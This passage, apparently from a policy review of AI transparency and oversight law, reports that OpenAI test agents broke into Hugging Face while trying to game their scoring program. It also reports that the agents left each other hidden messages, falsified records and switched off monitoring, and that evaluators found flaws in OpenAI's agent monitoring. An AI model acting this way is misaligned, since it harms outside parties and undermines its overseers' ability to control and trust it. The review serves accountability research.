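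Skilled users need time to find what matters. The Cochrane team spent about five years obtaining and analysing the Tamiflu reports, which was worthwhile because doctors were still prescribing the drug. A frontier model may have several successors within five years. Research access could still show over that period whether a developer's testing methods are sound, but decisions about a particular release require evaluators who already know the company's systems and can start at once.

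## What studies of AI developers' published documents have found

Researchers who study AI developers usually have only the documents that the companies publish, whereas those who study mines or water suppliers can count injuries and violations. To analyze the documents, researchers draw up a list of questions, such as whether a company states how much computing power it used to train a model, and check each document for answers. This method, which social scientists call coding, lets them compare companies or follow one company over several years. A second coder can repeat the work to see whether the answers depend on who reads the documents.

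Researchers who score these documents credit a disclosure without checking it, so a company that reports an outside test of its model for biological risks may get the same score whether the testers had two days or two months. Scores can also fall because the researchers ask harder questions than before.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One of the few records covering several years comes from university researchers who study foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored companies on 100 one-point indicators covering the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people obtain and use it.

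| Round | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, searches for six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

The average score rose by 21 points in the second round, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports that could include information not yet public. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reported that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been about 41, so most of the improvement came from companies answering a direct request. Some answers were easy to give, such as several companies' clarification that they used no human labour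 to create training data.

In the third round, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the average score had fallen almost to its 2023 level. But they had substantially revised the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release. The group of companies had changed too, and six of the thirteen did not submit a report.

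About five points of the fall in the 2025 average come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which the index had not scored before. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 2, 6, 14 and 29 points respectively. They may have disclosed less, or the new indicators may have been harder for them. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, which would require scoring the 2025 documents against the old indicators.

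At least part of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although the index's criteria still included all three. The title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* is still stronger than the averages justify, though the article mentions the change in criteria.

The index is also only a rough guide to safety disclosure, because a company earns one point for stating how much water it used in training, the same as for publishing its risk thresholds. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published some evaluations of their models' risks, but often described the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

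Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, but companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

The 2025 round was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it. The index therefore describes the industry just before SB 53 took effect and cannot yet show what the law changed.

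### What companies posted under California's training-data law

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The first summaries posted under AB 2013, the California law that xAI is challenging in court, therefore give an early indication of what a legal duty adds to voluntary disclosure.

Shen and colleagues examined the documents that three companies posted. OpenAI published a short statement that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data generated by AI models. Google published a similarly short statement covering all its generative AI services, from search to YouTube, and acknowledged that the datasets might include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item on the law's list. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three documents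 was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright, or to lead companies to change how they train their models.

Some of this vagueness comes from the statute, AB 2013. After industry objections, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", so even a very general statement may comply. The law also sets no standard format, which makes companies' summaries hard to compare, and names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to sue under California's unfair competition law, where the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

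A precise answer could cost a developer far more than that, because it might help a copyright owner sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Developers therefore have a good reason to say as little as the law allows.

Readers would also struggle to catch a false statement. Questioning a model cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the company paid the workers who labelled it. Shen and colleagues compare the problem with food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies later stopped random checks, even though a laboratory can measure vitamins directly.

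### Changes to safety frameworks that developers did not announce

A developer's safety framework is useful to outsiders only if they know which version applies and how it differs from the last one. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader could learn about such changes from the developer's own account, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements that the company will or may do something. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company bound itself, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.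 Replacing "will" with "may" therefore counted as material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not.

Developers had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight contained 392 material changes.

| What a reader could learn from the developer's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
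| Only that the commitment, or others like it, had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64 per cent of material changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. The table leaves out another 88 material changes in the other four pairs, which were all xAI's. Zhu found no account of those revisions. Including them would raise the share of changes that went completely unmentioned from 30 to 43 per cent.

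In an early version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling external research and government access for model releases. The next version kept only a clause that lets OpenAI decide when to use third-party evaluators, and OpenAI left this change out of its twelve-item list of changes. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It removed the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

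Other developers were open about loosening a commitment. Meta stated in its list of changes that it would now deploy, with safeguards, some models it had promised not to release.

Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, such changes make up just under half of all material changes. The study therefore does not establish that the frameworks became weaker overall. It also did not measure how important each commitment was.

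Developers clearly announced 48 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment, but only 30 per cent of those that weakened or removed one. They failed to mention 30 per cent of the strengthening changes and 33 per cent of the others, so the difference lies mainly in how clearly they described the changes they did mention. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what they have added.

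These results depend on many small judgements. Zhu was the only human coder. Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the sample, helped with the first round of coding and did the later checks. The coders agreed well on which changes were material but less well on how clearly a developer had announced them. When Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, the share of changes that went unmentioned fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the headline figure fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so the headline figure is the more reliable of the two.

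A marked-up copy of the old text, showing every deletion and insertion, avoids much of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the copy marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Readers of the marked-up copy still had to work out which edits mattered.

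### Frameworks before and after SB 53

Some early assessments of SB 53 examined the statute rather than the documents companies wrote under it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), for example, scored the law's text against ten principles and concluded that it provides only "disclosure of intent". Zhu's data allow a rough comparison of the companies' frameworks.

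Developers' accounts of their revisions failed to identify clearly 60 per cent of the material changes in the three revisions completed before 2026, and 67 per cent in the five completed after SB 53 took effect. But only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a revision in both groups, and their figures moved in opposite directions, Anthropic's from 56 to 67 per cent and Google DeepMind's from 75 to 48. The comparison also omits four revisions from 2026 for which Anthropic published marked-up copies. It is not good evidence that the law made developers either more or less open about their changes.

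SB 53's requirement that companies justify material changes may also be the wrong one, because a company can justify a change without listing what it rewrote. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

A legal duty to explain changes also needs someone to enforce it. In June 2026 xAI issued a revision of its framework with 44 material changes, and Zhu found no published explanation. One change replaced a numerical limit with general criteria. The old limit required xAI's model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which was lenient but which an outsider could check. The missing explanation does not prove that xAI broke the law, because SB 53 does not define a material change to a framework and Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments.

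A company's own explanation is better evidence of why it changed a document than the date of the change. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying this aligned the schedule with "regulatory obligations". The EU's code requires a review at least once a year, so Microsoft seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice with the legal minimum. This is only one commitment, but it shows how a law can weaken a company's framework.

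#### Anthropic's two frameworks

A company could also respond to an enforceable duty by keeping its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones. Anthropic, the clearest test case, issued a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In the new document, Anthropic promises to publish and justify updates within 30 days. This promise follows the law's wording so closely that Anthropic almost certainly wrote it with SB 53 in mind. Anthropic also promises a list of changes, which the law does not require, so in this respect the law seems to have led to fuller publication.

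Anthropic then rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one. Anthropic openly explained that it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and could not make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk.

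Anthropic's account of this rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words but did not mention every change. It left out that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and that its promises about security audits had moved to the compliance framework, the document written for the law. The old policy said that Anthropic expected independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls and tests by expert attackers. The compliance framework is less specific, saying that the company regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed.

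The separation between Anthropic's compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy may matter in court. If the framework is the one SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, the company could presumably depart from the policy without risking a fine for breaking the framework, although the ban on misleading statements would still apply.

Anthropic had already loosened the same policy in October 2024, almost a year before SB 53 became law, so the timing of the 2026 rewrite does not show that SB 53 caused it. In the 2024 revision, Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with one to "act promptly" to reduce risk, and 82 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy in 2026 because it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own.

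The two documents are also linked. In June and July 2026, Anthropic revised the compliance framework's risk thresholds, partly to match changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. It seems to have changed the voluntary policy before the legal document. By July it had issued four versions of the compliance framework, but the first three were no longer on its website when Zhu looked for them. Readers could see Anthropic's list of changes but could not check it against the earlier texts.

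WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, had given none of them more than a C+. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". These are the evaluators' judgements and, like Zhu's figures, do not show what the companies would have done without SB 53.

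### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead readers of their safety reports, because a published framework is a written record that regulators can use if a claim proves false. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, tried to hold OpenAI to its published framework.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to follow its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. For models in that category, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According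 to the Midas Project, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

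Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. If the critics read the original text correctly, OpenAI used a report about one model to relax a commitment that covered all its models. Zhu's method would not detect such a change, because the framework stayed the same.

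The model's autonomy was even harder for outsiders to determine. OpenAI cited indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first in public tests of autonomous work.

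Without the published framework, the Midas Project could not have cited a specific promise. Before SB 53, a broken promise would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI, whereas now it could lead to a fine. But the Midas Project could not see the full results of the autonomy tests, the advisory group's reasoning, or which safeguards OpenAI had in place on the day of release. An inspector with a right to OpenAI's records could have checked all of these. The inspector would still have had to decide what the framework meant and, because nobody had a definitive test, whether indirect tests were good enough.

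The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February, saying only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI. The public could not tell whether officials had asked OpenAI for its test results or had taken no action. Three months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement of the law would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

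## What happened when outsiders were given access to AI developers

The Midas Project had to base its argument about GPT-5.3-Codex on documents that OpenAI had chosen to publish. Since then, a few outsiders have worked inside OpenAI, read its records and questioned its staff, nearly always with its permission. These cases show what access can reveal and how a company can limit it, but they are too few to show how often access works.

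### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, but many found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

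On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms. They would spend two days at OpenAI, later extended to six over three visits, and answer seven questions:

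- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed, a question OpenAI asked them to add.

The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreement excluded both subjects. The investigation therefore covered the agents' actions but little of the company's conduct, which is mainly what a regulator would need to know about when deciding whether to seek a penalty.

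Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program operated. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of their records, though every case the investigators found was a small-scale trial.

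Some of these findings corrected what officials believed. On 3 August, relying on press reports, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts from other states had written to OpenAI that the agents meant to steal an answer key. A company that believed this would lock the key away, but impossible tasks would still give agents a reason to cheat.

### How complete the evidence was

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts. This second set came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and it included some transcripts the investigators already had.

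Wijk and colleagues could test whether the new set was complete because they also had a copy of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor with only one set of records could not have made this check, which is a reason for a law to entitle auditors to several kinds of record.

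The investigators also could not question the unreleased research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. In its general proposal for such inquiries, METR had asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

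The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so AI agents did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making several mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The investigators would have needed more time, and preferably a capable model from another company, neither of which a legal right to the transcripts would have given them.

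OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the scope and general terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and had the investigators paraphrase others. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

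They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The strongest case for a legal right of access may be that investigators who have one don't depend on developers to invite them back.

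### Why no Californian reporting rule applied

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, reports that Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The breach seems to have caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm. SB 53 also covers some deception by models, but the agents falsified the records to fool an automated scorer, and nobody had shown that this made a catastrophe more likely. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably not have applied either.

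OpenAI did notify European Union authorities of the breach, and the EU's code of practice has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. But GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. EU authorities could know about the breach for months while another developer kept using a test environment with the same weakness.

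GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its owner, and carry out a plan to fix what went wrong. GovAI also suggests trying a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

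On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

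That definition would have included the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably have excluded the earlier message boards, which might have served as a warning, and any case in which an agent disabled monitoring inside the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A near-miss rule like GovAI's would cover these events, but officials would have many more reports to read and would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

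### What officials did with the public facts

The fifteen attorneys general acted before any outside investigator had reported. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, told it not to punish whistleblowers, and demanded that it stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it had control. Most of their facts came from journalists and Hugging Face's technical account. They cited no power to inspect OpenAI's records, so at that stage they could only try to have the records preserved.

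In October 2025 the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, decided not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company made several concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety (MLex, *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization*, 2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes Bonta's agreement with OpenAI as binding and says it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta obtained these terms because OpenAI wanted his office not to oppose the restructuring, and a state cannot count on having the same leverage over other developers.

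California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and later served a subpoena. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, but no court has yet tested the allegations.

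The subpoena is the closest thing in these cases to a legal right of access, and by the state's account OpenAI handed over very little in response. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, three invited researchers with no legal powers saw far more of the evidence than the attorney general of OpenAI's home state did. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will keep doing so.

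Still, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many were trivial.

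The state then put that admission in its lawsuit. Other developers may conclude that they should tell officials as little as possible, the problem GovAI's safe harbour is meant to solve.

The civil penalties alone would hardly change that calculation. IBTimes UK reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. That is about what the outside investigators spent on computing credit in six days. A court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking an injunction and any profits OpenAI gained through misconduct. The EU's maximum fine for an incomplete answer to a formal request for information is far larger.

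### What the companies promised evaluators

Public alarm about the breach also led developers to promise regular access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

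That month evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models.

The terms discussed in the negotiations that followed were less generous than the promises. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

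If both replies are accurate, Anthropic's promise does not yet cover newcomers, and OpenAI's depends on what it considers confidential. Reuters also cites a person who had dealt with the companies as saying that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

The companies have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Few organisations can do this work, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the bar applied to whole organisations, each company would have fewer qualified evaluators, and no single group could compare the two companies.

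### A trial run and three dismissals

METR and Redwood tried embedded evaluation at OpenAI in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on a company device and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

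OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. Readers of the summary were therefore less able to judge its completeness than readers of the Hugging Face report, whose authors could say when something important was missing. Keeping an unfixed flaw secret is sensible, but that does not justify stopping evaluators from disclosing that something was redacted.

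In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff what it called employee-like access to its offices, internal tools and systems. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, apart from some categories that Anthropic considers especially likely to leak, such as the designs of its models. Withholding model designs could matter for safety, because some new designs may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

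OpenAI was in a dispute over the same subject. Early that month it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny the leak and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

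Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees could become less willing to talk to evaluators. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang said she worried that "employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". California's law would not clearly protect an employee who talked too freely to a METR evaluator, because its whistleblower chapter mainly covers reports to the attorney general and federal authorities. A right to interview staff would be much more useful if the law protected the people interviewed.

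### The November agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
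| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo may say if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

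If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. If Apollo had the monitoring logs, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Without them, it could tell readers only that an unconfirmed conversation had limited one of its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

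The access is still considerable. OpenAI says the groups will see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Few if any outsiders could examine such material at a commercial developer before 2026. thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators and considers their projects valuable, but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

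He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, will have to judge compliance and not safety. They will not need OpenAI to agree to the scope of their audits, but state law might not entitle them to experiment on an unfinished model, as OpenAI is voluntarily offering to let Apollo do.

Goodfire's agreement looks more like a consulting contract than an audit, which may be useful to OpenAI but adds little outside oversight. thezvi cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator would struggle to seem independent while the company it was evaluating might buy it, and Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer does not clearly cover a rejected offer.

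### What governments have seen

Government specialists had voluntary access to OpenAI's systems well before the breach. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with the company on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to the product and later found two previously unknown security flaws in it. At first its team thought an attacker could not use them, but further work showed that, combined with another technique, the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse under a similar arrangement.

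This illustrates the security case for secrecy. If CAISI had published its findings immediately, criminals would have had a method of attack before OpenAI could respond. The secrecy was temporary, since OpenAI described the flaws in September 2025, about two months after the work. The case for permanent secrecy is stronger when a test produces instructions for a weapon, because nobody can withdraw published instructions the way a developer can repair software.

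The objection is that the public knows about this success only because OpenAI chose to describe it. Outsiders cannot tell from its account how many other problems officials raised, how many OpenAI declined to fix, or whether the officials' tests were any good. Marcus made a similar complaint about the secret federal evaluation framework, that a company can advertise passing a secret test while customers have no idea how hard it was.

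An agency that keeps its methods secret could still publish how many serious flaws it found and how many remain unresolved, without describing any of them. Government evaluators have sometimes disclosed more than this. GovAI lists them among the sources from which the public learned of recent incidents involving AI agents.

Leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how to carry it out, as Reuters notes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. These commitments are so vague that it would be difficult to show that any programme of outside assessment broke them.

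### Which changes came from access, and which from publicity

The clearest effect of access has been to get flaws fixed. CAISI found weaknesses that OpenAI apparently had not known about, as did METR and Redwood in their pilot, and OpenAI worked to fix them. Publicity could not have prompted these repairs, because the public did not know about the flaws. In both cases, the evidence that the flaws were fixed is OpenAI's own word. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix them, so neither case shows that access would make a company fix something expensive that it would rather leave alone.

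Access also led to better evidence. Investigators who had seen the first set of Hugging Face transcripts pointed out what was missing, which a critic with only the published report could not have known. OpenAI then widened the set.

OpenAI made larger changes after the breach became public. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and began rewriting its safety rules, The Next Web reported in August. The breach alone may have prompted these changes, and OpenAI had also read private drafts of the outside investigation by then. METR did not publish its report until 26 August, so public reaction to its findings cannot explain steps OpenAI had already taken. The request for a stricter SB 53 also came five days before the report.

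The September promises of embedded evaluation also followed the publicity. By the time the evaluators had contracts, OpenAI had narrowed the access it was offering, and it faced no legal penalty for offering less than Altman had promised.

California's lawsuit also began with public facts, since Hugging Face and the press had described the breach before Bonta opened his formal investigation. The lawsuit may lead to more access than the subpoena did, because the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over records about the 80 losses of control.

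## Proposals for dividing information among the public, regulators and auditors

California's attorney general and OpenAI's evaluators had to get information from the company through individual demands or contracts. Several proposals would decide in advance which information the public, regulators and auditors each receive. These proposals are based mainly on argument and comparisons with other industries, and none includes a test of whether a particular division of information makes developers behave more safely.

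### Different detail for different recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes differential disclosure, in which developers give some recipients more detail than others. Under this scheme, government would receive all the reported information, including details of training data, computing power and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards, such as test results, incidents and near misses. For example, if a model had helped someone write malware, other developers would learn what happened but not how the model had been trained.

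A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to join, although a company that tests very little could presumably report very little and still receive the others' findings. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith, but someone would have to judge whether they had done so.

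The scheme relies most heavily on government. Officials would need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and Kolt and colleagues accept that governments would have to build much of this capacity. The public would not receive the information, but independent experts would advise officials on what to ask for, which would give people outside government and industry some influence.

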